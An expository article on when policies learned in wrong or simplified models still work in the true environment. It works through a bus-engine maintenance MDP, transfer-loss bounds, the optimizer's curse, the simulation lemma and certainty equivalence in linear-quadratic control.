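# When policies learned in a wrong or simplified model work in the real environment

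## Models, policies and what it means for a policy to transfer

People and machines often choose how to act by using a model, which is a stand-in for the world. A bus company plans maintenance from a table of wear rates, a robotics team trains a walking controller in a physics simulator, and a poker program solves a smaller version of poker. The true environment is the process in which the plan is carried out and its results count. In these examples, it includes the real buses, floors and opponents.

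No model is exactly right, but the effect of its errors on a policy varies enormously. Some policies learned in poor models work almost perfectly, while others learned in models that fit the data closely are worthless. Reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn to act from rewards), control theory, game theory and economics each have results on when to expect each outcome, and these results share a small set of ideas.

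### A bus engine as a decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Its states are the situations an agent can be in, and its actions are what the agent can do there. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The agent receives a reward at each step, and a discount factor between zero and one sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

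Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses an example small enough to check by hand, adapted from a problem by the economist John Rust. Each period, a maintenance manager finds a bus engine in good or worn condition and either keeps or replaces it. Keeping a good engine earns 1, and with probability 0.5 the engine is worn by the next period. Keeping a worn engine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing an engine in either condition costs 0.5 and guarantees a good engine next period. The discount factor is 0.9.

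A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value from a given starting state is the expected sum of discounted rewards. Under the policy "never replace", a worn engine earns 0.2 at every step forever, which is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. From a good engine, the value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × V + 0.5 × 2), so V is 3.45. The policy "keep a good engine, replace a worn one" does better, with a value of 5.34 from a good engine and 4.31 from a worn one.

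No policy beats those figures from either state, so this policy is optimal. It is also a best response to the environment. A best response, a term also used for games, is a policy or action that is optimal given a stated environment, belief or behaviour of other players.

### Three ways for a model to be wrong

In practice the manager does not know that the wear probability is 0.5 and has to estimate it. If 9 of 25 good engines wear out, the estimate is 0.36, and if 16 do, it is 0.64. The model has the right form, so the mistake is only sampling error and will shrink with more data. Rawat fitted 200 models of the engine at each of eight sample sizes. The error in the optimal value averaged 0.50 with 25 observations for each combination of state and action, and 0.036 with 5,000. Using 200 times as much data reduced the error by a factor of about 14, close to the square-root rate that statisticians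 expect.

Modellers also leave things out deliberately, usually to make the problem solvable. Suppose the manager considers only this period's takings. Keeping a worn engine earns 0.2 and replacing it costs 0.5, so the manager never replaces it, and gets 3.45 from a good engine when 5.34 was available. In Rawat's simulated fishery, an agent that likewise maximises current profit catches 50% more than the stock can sustain, and the stock collapses within about fifteen periods. After 500 periods, the agent's reward is 753 units below the best policy's, while a rule that takes the same small catch every period falls only 447 units short.

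A misspecified model class is a set of candidate models that does not contain the true environment, so no amount of data can make the model correct. If the bus company's records omit engine condition, for example, every model the manager can fit treats all engines alike. In any such model, keeping an engine pays more than replacing it, and replacement improves nothing, so the best policy is again never to replace. A million more records would make the averages more precise but would not change that policy.

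*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs a misfit that, unlike the previous one, would be hard to spot. An outcome rises in proportion to a treatment, such as a dose between 0 and 1, peaks just short of the maximum dose, and then falls steeply to zero. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all doses, fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is at a dose of 0.99, the paper's formulas give the line a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 6 per cent of the peak outcome, which is a very good fit by most standards. But the line slopes upwards throughout, so the best dose according to the line is 1, where the predicted outcome is 99.5 per cent of the peak and the true outcome is zero.

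### Transfer loss and the 2e inequality

The transfer loss is the best value attainable in the true environment minus the true value of the policy that was optimal in the model. For the manager who starts with a good engine and never replaces it, the loss is 5.34 − 3.45 = 1.89. For the dose analyst, it is the entire peak outcome.

There is a simple upper limit on this loss. Write J(π) for the true value of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for its value in the model. Suppose the two never differ by more than e, whichever policy one looks at. Let π* be the best policy in the true environment and π̂ the best policy in the model. The loss then splits into three differences:

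J(π*) − J(π̂) = (J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)) + (Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)) + (Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂))

The first and third differences are the model's errors on π* and π̂, and each is at most e. The second difference cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. So the transfer loss is at most 2e.

*Approximate Planning*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning, proves a slightly more general version in which the agent finds only a nearly optimal policy in the model, and that policy's shortfall in the model adds to the limit. Choosing a policy as if the estimated model were exactly true is called certainty equivalence, and this inequality is the basic reason it can work.

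Numbers from Rawat's appendix illustrate the inequality. Two actions have true values of 3 and 5, but a model values them at 4.5 and 4. The highest value in the model, 4.5, is only 0.5 below the highest true value, 5. However, the action that is best in the model has a true value of 3, so choosing it loses 2. The largest error, e, is 1.5, so the limit on the loss is 2e, or 3. A multiple smaller than 2 would not hold in general. If the true values are 2.01 and 5 and the model values are 3.51 and 3.50, the largest error is still 1.5, but the loss is 2.99.

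The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the company's accounts overstate every period's earnings by 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, that adds 10 to the value of every policy from every state. Then e is 10 and the inequality allows a loss of 20, but the ranking of the policies is unchanged and the true loss is zero. By the three-way split, the loss is at most the model's overestimate of the chosen policy minus its overestimate of the truly best one, so an error that all policies share cancels.

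Errors can also differ between policies and still do no harm. If the wear probability in the engine model is set to 1, every good engine is worn a period later. Starting from a good engine, the value of "keep good, replace worn" then falls from 5.34 to 2.89 and the value of "never replace" falls from 3.45 to 2.80, so the first policy still ranks higher, though narrowly. The same equations show that "keep good, replace worn" is optimal at every wear probability from 0 to 1, so the same actions are optimal here under quite different transition models.

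All 1,600 engine models that Rawat fitted led to the truly optimal policy, even those with 25 observations and clearly wrong values. The experiment clearly separates errors in value from errors in policy. But it is weak evidence on how much data a manager needs, because the wear rate was the only quantity subject to sampling error and no estimate of it could have changed the decision.

The inequality is also useful only when the error is small for every policy, because e is the largest error over all policies, not the average. In the dose example, the average error is tiny, but the error at a dose of 1 is almost the full height of the peak. Using the inequality in advance requires knowing e or deriving it from errors in the one-step probabilities and rewards.

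### Why optimisation makes errors worse than average

The worst error can matter even though only one of many policies is chosen, because an optimiser picks the policy with the highest value in the model. A policy can rank highest because it is good or because the model overestimates its value.

Suppose the manager compares three maintenance schedules, each with a true value of 5. The estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1. The manager picks the schedule with the highest estimate, which averages 5.85 and so overstates the schedule's value by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) worked through this case in *The Optimizer's Curse* and found that the average overestimate grows with the number of options, to 1.03 standard deviations with four and 1.54 with ten.

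The effect does not depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a two-step proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

Disappointment and transfer loss are different quantities. When all three schedules are worth 5, the manager loses nothing by the choice, and only the forecast is wrong. As the true values move apart, the forecast gets better, but a wrong choice now causes a transfer loss. The table shows this for three options with equally spaced true values. Its figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), published after an error in their simulation had made the original overestimates too small.

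| Gap between neighbouring true values (in standard deviations of the estimates) | Average overestimate of the chosen option (same units) | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the errors are pure noise, the manager can judge the winning schedule on data that wasn't used to choose it. Another remedy, recommended by Smith and Winkler, is a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. This removes the average disappointment if the prior expectations are sound, though Ben-Haim reasonably asks where those probabilities should come from.

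More data does not correct misspecification. Refitting the dose line to a second unlimited sample gives the same line, the same dose and the same false prediction. Researchers use the term model exploitation for this kind of predicted gain, which comes from the model's errors and disappears in the true environment.

Bastani and colleagues tested how large such gains can look in a realistic setting, the placement of refugees in cities where they are likely to find work. They simulated refugees whose chances of employment depended on the person and on the place, but not on the combination of the two. With every city filled to capacity, no assignment could do better than a random one. They then trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used the models to assign 1,000 more to 43 locations, and used the same models to estimate the benefit. An approach copied from an earlier study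 of real refugee data gave an estimated employment gain of around 60 per cent, although the true gain was zero. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent using similar methods.

The simulation does not show that the real matching systems fail, as Bastani and colleagues note. The team behind one of them has since estimated its gains without relying on a predictive model. The simulation does discredit the method of evaluation, which is common. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement, 53 judged the decision by the same kind of model that had produced it, and 35 of those used the very same model. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes a search for policies that give up some estimated value for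 a better chance that a separate test will confirm the improvement.

### What to ask of a policy that comes from a model

Before trusting a policy learned in a wrong or simplified model, one needs to know how the model is wrong, what can still be guaranteed about the policy, and what would break that guarantee. One also needs to know whether the agent's behaviour changes the data. This is easy to overlook because in ordinary statistics the data do not depend on how the analyst uses the results.

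Suppose that, in the true environment of the bus engine example, keeping a worn engine earns 0.9 instead of 0.2, and nothing else changes. The best policy is then never to replace an engine, which has a value of 9.18 starting from a good engine. A manager whose model still uses 0.2 will replace every worn engine immediately, which has a value of 5.34, so the transfer loss is 3.84. Experience will not reduce this loss, because the manager never keeps a worn engine and so never sees what keeping one earns. Everything the manager does see matches the model: good engines earn 1, half of them wear out each period, and each replacement costs 0.5.

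## A decision problem whose transition probabilities were estimated with error

To use the 2e inequality, a modeller needs a figure for e, the model's largest error about the value of any policy. Nobody can measure e directly, because that would mean trying every policy in the true environment. But a modeller can often estimate the error in a single step, such as the gap between the estimated and true probabilities of wear. The simulation lemma converts this one-step error into an upper bound on e. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to work out how much experience an agent needs before it can rely on its model.

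### From one-step errors to errors in value

Suppose the model has the right states, actions and rewards, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. No policy can be worth more than 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The transition table has one row for each state and action, listing the probability of each next state. A row's error is the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the true ones, and ε is the largest error of any row. If the true probability of wear is 0.5 and the model has 0.505, the probability of no wear is also off by 0.005, so ε is 0.01 if no other row has a larger error. Estimating a 50:50 row to about that precision takes some 10,000 observations.

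Now fix a policy and write V(s) for its true value from state s and V̂(s) for its value in the model. Each value is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state s′:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting one line from the other, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′), gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)) V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) (V(s′) − V̂(s′))

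The last sum is an average of the value errors one step later, so it is no larger than D, the largest value error in any state. The other sum is the effect of one wrong row. Both rows add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every V(s′) leaves this sum unchanged. The true values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1−γ)) in size. The effect of the wrong row is therefore at most ε/(2(1−γ)), and

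D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)) + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)²).

This holds for every policy, so D can serve as e, and the transfer loss is at most twice D, or γε/(1−γ)². One factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because a single wrong step can lead to a state worth that much less, and the other because the agent may take a wrong step in every period.

When ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. If γ is 0.99 and ε is still 0.01, the bound rises to 99 out of a possible 100, so it is almost uninformative.

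### How much of the pessimism is real

Part of the 99 is an artifact of the proof. The argument above adds an error of ε at every step. With ε = 0.01, the errors add up to 2 after 200 steps, which is the largest total difference two probability distributions can have and occurs only when they do not overlap. The sum keeps growing past that limit and reaches 3 after 300 steps.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed this waste by following the overlap instead. They compare where the agent may be after t steps in the true environment and in the model, and ask how much probability the two distributions share. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap, so at least 37 per cent remains after 200 steps. Rewards agree on the shared part, and elsewhere they differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

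D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/2)).

As before, the states and actions are identical, rewards are between 0 and 1, and every row is within ε. (Kearns and Singh originally limited the error in each entry of the table, and later authors switched to whole rows.) Lobel and Parr also allow for errors in the rewards. They use a two-state example to show that no smaller limit on the value error holds in general. In the true environment, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the model, it has probability ε/2 at each step of moving to a state with reward 0, where it stays forever. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the value is 100 in the true environment and 66.9 in the model.

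That example contains no choices, so it involves no transfer loss. Twice the tight limit is still a valid limit on the loss, but it may not be the lowest one. A small extension of the example illustrates how much an agent can lose. A manager has to buy one of two engines, each of which earns 1 per period until it fails for good. In the model, both fail with probability 0.005 per period, but in reality one never fails and the other fails with probability 0.01. Each row of the model's transition probabilities is within 0.01 of the truth, and the engines are equally good in the model. The table shows the loss if the manager picks the one that can fail.

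| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Limit on the loss, older lemma | Limit on the loss, tight version | Loss from the wrong engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 66 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 1,666 | 909 |

When future rewards count heavily, tiny errors in a transition table can make a policy lose most of the attainable value, but in many problems the loss is much smaller. Jamieson's 2026 lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning help to explain why by writing the lemma as an exact equation. The error in a policy's value is γ times a sum over states. Each term multiplies the discounted number of visits to a state in the model by the error that the wrong row causes in the average value of the next state. A wrong probability therefore matters little if the policy rarely reaches that row, or if the possible next states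 are worth about the same.

Suppose the manager in the bus engine problem estimates the wear probability at 0.36 when it is really 0.5, so that ε is 0.28. Rewards run from −0.5 to 1, which multiplies every limit by 1.5. The older lemma allows a value error of 18.9, more than the whole range of possible values, and the tight version allows 8.4. The actual error for the policy "keep a good engine, replace a worn one" is 0.98. The policy makes about 7.55 discounted visits to a good engine, the wear probability is off by 0.14, and a good engine is worth only 1.03 more than a worn one. Multiplying these three numbers and the discount factor of 0.9 gives 0.98. The transfer loss is zero because the manager chooses the same policy as with the true probability.

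### Planning less far ahead

Since the effect of model error grows so quickly with γ, an agent can sometimes do better by planning with a smaller discount factor than the one used to judge it. Suppose engine A earns 1 per period and engine B earns 0.9, and both truly fail with probability 0.01. In the manager's records, which cover 100 periods for each engine, A failed twice and B once. With γ at 0.99, A is worth 33.6 in the model and B is worth 45.2, so the manager buys B and gives up 5.0 in true value. With γ at 0.8, the values are 4.63 and 4.33, and the manager correctly buys A. The smaller factor puts more weight on the earnings, which the manager knows, and less on the distant future, where errors in the failure rates build up. But if the records had been right about those rates, buying A would have lost the manager 11.7.

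Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, put this trade-off into a formula. The agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and estimates each row from n samples. It plans with γ, but its policy is judged with a larger factor, γ*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the transfer loss is at most

R(γ* − γ)/((1−γ*)(1−γ)) + (2R/(1−γ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n))

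Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that are optimal under at least one transition table, given the known rewards. The term before the plus sign is the loss from planning with γ smaller than γ*. It is zero when γ equals γ*, and more data does not reduce it. The term after the plus sign comes from error in the estimated table. It shrinks with more data but grows with γ.

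One reason for the growth is that N depends on γ. When γ is 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be optimal, barring ties. Jiang and colleagues proved that N never falls as γ rises, and that it eventually reaches at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies. A small discount factor therefore limits which policies the agent can choose. Statisticians do something similar when they fit a simple curve to a few noisy points, because a more flexible curve would follow the noise.

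They tested the idea on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, estimating each row of transition probabilities from 2 to 20 samples and evaluating policies with a discount factor of 0.99. As the discount factor used for planning rose, the chosen policy's value in the model rose steadily, but its value in the true environment rose and then fell. With more data, the peak moved towards higher planning discount factors.

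The experiment supports the explanation, but the effect was modest. Average true values differed by at most about 12 units out of a possible 100 across planning factors. Random problems also favour short horizons, because any given action can lead to half of the states and few early mistakes have lasting consequences. The formula is too loose for choosing a planning factor, since at a factor of 0.9 its term for the loss from short-sightedness is already 90 out of 100.

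The loss from planning over a shorter horizon depends on the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identified features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the model is accurate. A single horizon for the whole problem may also be too crude. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon for each state according to the largest cumulative model error nearby, which made policy learning markedly more efficient in the paper's experiments.

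### A simulator that is wrong in one place

The simulation lemma requires every row of transition probabilities to be nearly right. A simulator may instead be exact almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, proved that in the worst case such a simulator saves essentially none of the trials needed in the true environment. This holds even if the simulator is wrong for only one state-action pair, as long as the agent does not know which pair it is.

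The proof uses a problem like this one. An agent chooses one of 1,000 doors, and a coin toss behind that door decides whether the agent gets a reward. One coin gives a reward with probability 0.6, and the rest are fair. In the simulator, every coin is fair. Only one row of the simulator's transition probabilities is wrong, but the simulator would be the same whichever door had the better coin, so the agent has to search as if it had no simulator. The number of real trials this takes is proportional to the number of doors divided by the square of the better coin's advantage. Here that is a constant times 1,000/0.1², or 100,000.

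An agent that trusts this simulator loses only 0.1. Jiang also describes a worse case, a grid in which a wall separates the agent from the reward. The real wall has one gate, but the simulated wall is solid. Every policy earns nothing in the simulator, so planning there gives no guidance. The agent has to test the real wall piece by piece.

In both cases the simulator is too pessimistic. Requiring its best value to be at least as high as the best true value is not enough. A simulator with a gate in the wrong place meets that requirement, but after one failed attempt the agent corrects the error and is left with a solid wall. Jiang's stricter condition requires the best value to remain at least as high as the best true value whichever of the wrong rows are replaced with the true ones. A simulator with the real gate and three imaginary ones satisfies this condition, because the real gate stays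 open however many imaginary ones the agent removes.

Under this condition, the agent can repair the simulator using real trials. It computes the best policy in the simulator, tries it in the real environment, and stops if the return is close to the simulator's prediction. If the return falls well short, the policy must be reaching a state-action pair whose transition probabilities are wrong in the simulator. The agent then repeats the policy until it has enough data on some state-action pair, replaces that pair's transition probabilities with the observed frequencies, and plans again. With k wrong pairs, H steps per trial and a desired accuracy of η, the number of real trials is at most of the order of k²H⁴/η³, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound does not include the number of states.

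Engineers often cannot edit a complicated simulator, so Jiang offers a variant that ends a simulated trial whenever it reaches a state-action pair that the agent has found to be wrong. The limit then grows only with H², but the agent gives up every route through such a pair, including good ones. Both methods alternate between the simulator and the true environment. Jiang proves that some alternation is necessary, because an agent that gathers all its real data before consulting the simulator cannot get the same saving.

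The bus manager who underestimates what a worn engine earns, and so replaces every one, has a model that violates the condition. The returns match the model's forecast, so this method would never correct the error. Pessimistic errors like this one persist because the agent avoids the situations that would reveal them, whereas over-optimistic errors lead the agent into those situations and get corrected.

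When the condition fails, the guarantee weakens gradually, and the agent can count only on the lowest optimal value among the partly repaired models. Jiang acknowledges that, in practice, it may be unrealistic to expect a huge problem to have only a few wrong state-action pairs. A wrong friction coefficient, for instance, affects nearly every pair in which something moves.

### Using a model to rule out actions

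Feng, Yin and Yang (2019), in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?*, assume that every row is slightly wrong and that the agent knows the limit ε. Their agent uses the model only to discard actions. The value of an action here is what the agent gets by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. This value differs between the model and the true environment by at most ε/(1−γ)², by an argument much like the simulation lemma. If an action's value in the model is more than twice that amount below the best action's, it cannot be the best action in the true environment, so the agent discards it. The agent then uses real samples to choose among the remaining actions, and the number of samples grows with the number of those actions instead of the number of all actions.

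With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the margin is 2 and the maximum value is 10, so the test could eliminate many actions. With γ at 0.99, the margin is 200 and the maximum value is 100, so it eliminates none. If only one action remains in each state, the model's policy is already optimal in the true environment. If all actions tie in the model, the agent needs about as many samples as it would without the model. Feng and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than theirs if the model separates good actions from bad ones by a wide enough gap.

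A sailing problem in which the model was within 0.3 of the truth illustrates the unfavourable case. An agent that started from the model's action values did better at first than one that started from nothing, but both needed the same number of samples to reach high rewards. Because this experiment used the model only as a starting point for learning, it did not test the paper's own method, which uses the model to discard actions.

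### When models are close in a weaker sense

Total absolute difference is a poor measure of error when states are continuous. Suppose a command moves a robot arm to exactly 1.000 metres in the model and exactly 1.001 metres in reality. Most engineers would call the model excellent, but the two distributions do not overlap, so ε is 2, its maximum.

Weak convergence is a less strict standard. A sequence of models converges weakly to the truth if, for every state and action, the average of any bounded continuous function of the next state approaches its true average. The arm model converges weakly as its error shrinks from a millimetre towards zero. Models estimated from growing amounts of data typically do too, even when their total absolute difference from the truth does not shrink.

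Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, prove with a counterexample that this kind of closeness does not guarantee transfer. The states are the numbers from 0 to 2, and the controller starts at 0 and tries to minimise costs. In the true environment, every action leads to state 1. Two ordinary actions cost nothing at state 1 or below, and a third action always costs 3, so the lowest possible total cost is zero. In the model, an ordinary action moves the controller to 0.999 and keeps it there at no cost. A policy that does this is optimal in the model when starting from 0. Because the policy never reaches state 1 in the model, it can prescribe the third action there and still be optimal. In the true environment, the same policy reaches state 1 and incurs a cost of 3 in every later period. A more accurate model, with 0.9999 in place of 0.999,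 has the same problem.

The 2e inequality does not help here because e does not shrink as the model improves. However close the model's state is to 1, some policy assigns different actions to the two. Kara and Yüksel ensure transfer by requiring the policy to be optimal in the model from every starting state, which excludes the costly action at state 1. They also require costs and transitions that vary continuously, and convergence that still holds under small shifts in the state and action. Dynamic programming produces such policies because it finds a best action for every state, but a search that scores policies only by their return from one starting state may not.

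Noisy sensors can also help. If the distribution of sensor readings changes smoothly with the state, the controller cannot respond very differently to states 1 and 0.999. The values of all policies then converge uniformly, so e goes to zero and the 2e inequality becomes useful again.

Another of their examples shows that a model can become accurate for each action separately and still give a wrong forecast of cost. A controller sets a dial u between 0 and 1. In the model, the next state is spread evenly over an interval of length 1 that begins at uⁿ, while in truth the interval begins at 0 for every setting below 1. As n grows, the model becomes accurate for each fixed setting, even when measured by the total absolute difference between the modeled and true distributions. But there is always some setting, 0.990 when n is 100, for which the model's interval begins at 0.37, where costs happen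 to be lowest. The forecast cost is 1.10 per period, and the true cost is 1.42. The controller loses nothing, because all settings below 1 are in truth equally good, but the forecast never improves.

To put a number on the loss, one needs a measure that reflects how far apart the states are. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the robot arm it is one millimetre. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, show that if the rewards are right, the transfer loss is at most

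2γLw/(1−γ)

where w is the largest Wasserstein-1 distance between a row of the model and the true row, and L is the fastest rate at which the model's optimal value changes with the state. If the value changes by at most 1 per metre and w is a millimetre, the loss is at most 0.018 when γ is 0.9 and 0.198 when γ is 0.99. The formula has only one factor of 1/(1−γ), although L may itself grow with γ. For an agent that cares about its average cost per period, the limit is 2Lw, with no discount factor at all, provided that the state space is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the same L works for all discount factors close to 1.

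A sharper version of the bound replaces Lw with the largest error that any row causes in the average of the model's optimal value. In the bus engine example, with the wear probability estimated at 0.36, a good engine is worth 1.13 more than a worn one in the model. The estimate is off by 0.14, so the wrong row causes an error of 0.14 × 1.13, or about 0.16, and the transfer loss is at most 2.9. The older simulation lemma gives a bound of 37.8 for the same case, and the actual loss is zero.

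These results hold even if the policy jumps abruptly from one action to another, but the value must change gradually with the state. According to Zhou and colleagues, it does if rewards change at a limited rate and one step of the dynamics multiplies the distance between two states by a factor of less than 1/γ. A system in which small differences grow quickly can violate this condition. In linear systems with quadratic costs, the loss shrinks with the square of the model error once the model is close enough.

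## A linear system controlled with estimated parameters

In linear systems with quadratic costs, halving a small model error cuts the transfer loss to about a quarter. But some problems in this class have optimal controllers that fail if the model is wrong by one part in ten thousand.

Suppose an autopilot has to keep a boat on a straight line. The state x is the boat's distance from the line. Each period the autopilot applies a correction u, and currents add a random push w with mean 0 and variance 1. The next distance is

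x′ = ax + bu + w

where a is the fraction of the distance that persists and b is the strength of the boat's response to a correction. Each period costs x² + u², so both straying and steering are expensive, and the autopilot minimises the average cost per period over the long run. Control theorists call this problem the linear-quadratic regulator. The transfer loss is now the true cost of the model's controller minus the lowest attainable cost.

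Let a and b both be 1, and ignore the currents for the moment. Suppose starting at x leads to a total cost of px², for some number p. The autopilot then minimises u² + p(x + u)² by choosing u = −px/(1 + p). Substituting this back gives p² = p + 1, so p is 1.618. The best rule corrects 0.618 of the distance each period, a fraction engineers call the gain.

### Ignoring the noise

With the currents included, the expected value of p(x + u + w)² is p(x + u)² + p, because w has mean 0 and variance 1. The extra p does not depend on u, so the best gain is still 0.618. The noise adds 1.618 to the cost of every period, which is also the lowest possible average cost. A model that leaves out the currents therefore still gives the best gain, although it badly underestimates the cost.

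Herbert Simon proved a general version of this in 1956 while working on production planning for a paint factory. Managers had to set output and staffing each month without knowing future sales, and they had only desk calculators (Klein, *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*). Simon showed that if costs are quadratic, a planner can replace each uncertain future quantity with its expected value and still choose the best action for the current month. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, also proved the result for the first period's action. Knowing the first action is enough in practice because the planner can solve the problem again next month with new forecasts.

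The QuantEcon lecture *Certainty Equivalence* uses code to check the result for a system with a = 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.95. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the best gain stays the same, while the expected cost due to noise, calculated from the lecture's formula, rises from 0 to about 252.

The result depends on the noise being added to the state. Suppose instead that the boat's response b varies randomly from period to period, with mean 1 and variance 0.25. A large correction now adds uncertainty, so the best gain falls to 0.554. An autopilot that replaces b with its mean still uses a gain of 0.618, and its average loss per period is 1.822 instead of 1.804. The best action can also depend on the noise when the loss is not quadratic.

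A more important restriction is that Simon and Theil's theorem assumes the decision maker knows the model and is uncertain only about the shocks, as Hansen and Sargent (2004) point out in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*. The theorem therefore does not cover an autopilot with the wrong value of *a*.

### Why small parameter errors cost so little

Suppose the autopilot's designer estimates a, treats the estimate as exact, and computes the best gain for it. The true a is still 1, and b is known. The table shows the results.

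| Estimate of a | Gain | Cost forecast by the model | True cost | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.266 | 1.133 | 2.324 | 0.706 |
| 0.8 | 0.462 | 1.370 | 1.707 | 0.089 |
| 0.9 | 0.538 | 1.484 | 1.640 | 0.022 |
| 1.0 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.703 | 1.774 | 1.639 | 0.021 |
| 1.2 | 0.794 | 1.952 | 1.702 | 0.084 |
| 1.4 | 0.986 | 2.380 | 1.972 | 0.354 |

An estimate of 1.1, which is 10 per cent too high, raises the cost by only 1.3 per cent. Increasing the estimate to 1.2 doubles the error and quadruples the transfer loss. The model's forecast of the cost is much less accurate than its choice of controller. At an estimate of 1.1, the model overstates the cost of its own controller by 0.135, more than six times the transfer loss.

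The explanation is that the cost is flat near its minimum. In any period, the cost now plus the future cost is a quadratic function of the correction u. Its lowest point is at −0.618x, and a correction that misses this point by δ adds exactly (1 + p)δ², or 2.618δ². There is no term in δ itself, because at the minimum a slightly larger correction saves as much in future straying as it costs in steering. A controller with gain k misses by (k − 0.618)x, so its average loss is

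2.618 × (k − 0.618)² × (average of x²)

With an estimate of 1.1, the gain is off by 0.0854 and the average of x² is 1.096, which gives the loss of 0.021. For small errors in a, the gain changes by about 0.83 times the error, and the loss is about 2.1 times the error squared.

The 2e inequality cannot explain this result, because the largest error over all policies is infinite here. An autopilot with a low gain of 0.05 has a true cost of about 10.3, but in a model with a = 1.1 its distance from the line grows by 5 per cent per period, so its cost is infinite. The loss is small because the model overstates the costs of its own controller and the truly best one by similar amounts, 0.135 and 0.182, so the errors nearly cancel when the two are compared.

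*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that, for systems with any number of states and controls, the transfer loss is at most a constant times ε² if ε is small enough. Here a and b are matrices, and ε bounds the error in each. The proof first shows that a small ε changes p, which is now also a matrix, by at most a multiple of ε. The gains then also change by at most a multiple of ε, and the general form of the loss formula above squares that change.

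Collecting four times as much data typically halves the error in the estimated parameters, which cuts the loss to a quarter. An earlier analysis of controllers designed for the worst case in a range of plausible models had guaranteed only a loss proportional to ε.

The quadratic rate also reduces the loss from learning during operation. An autopilot that always follows its current rule may learn little about a and b separately, so it adds random variations to its corrections. These improve its estimates but make its control worse in the meantime. Because the loss from estimation error is quadratic in ε, small variations are enough, and with the best balance between the two effects the total loss over T periods grows roughly as √T. If the loss were proportional to ε, the variations would have to be larger and the total would grow roughly as T^(2/3). Over a million periods, the totals would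 be 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The planners at the paint factory had noticed a similar tolerance for errors in the cost function. According to Klein, they reported that overestimating costs by 100 per cent or underestimating them by 50 per cent would make their rule only 11 per cent more expensive than one based on the correct figures.

### How small the error has to be

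The autopilot can keep the boat near the line even when its estimate of a is far off. When the true a is 1, the distance is multiplied by 1 − k each period, so the boat stays near the line for any gain k between 0 and 2. Any estimate of a between 0 and about 2.35 gives such a gain. If the estimate is exactly 0, the model predicts that every deviation will vanish by itself, so the autopilot does nothing. The boat then drifts ever further from the line, and the loss is infinite.

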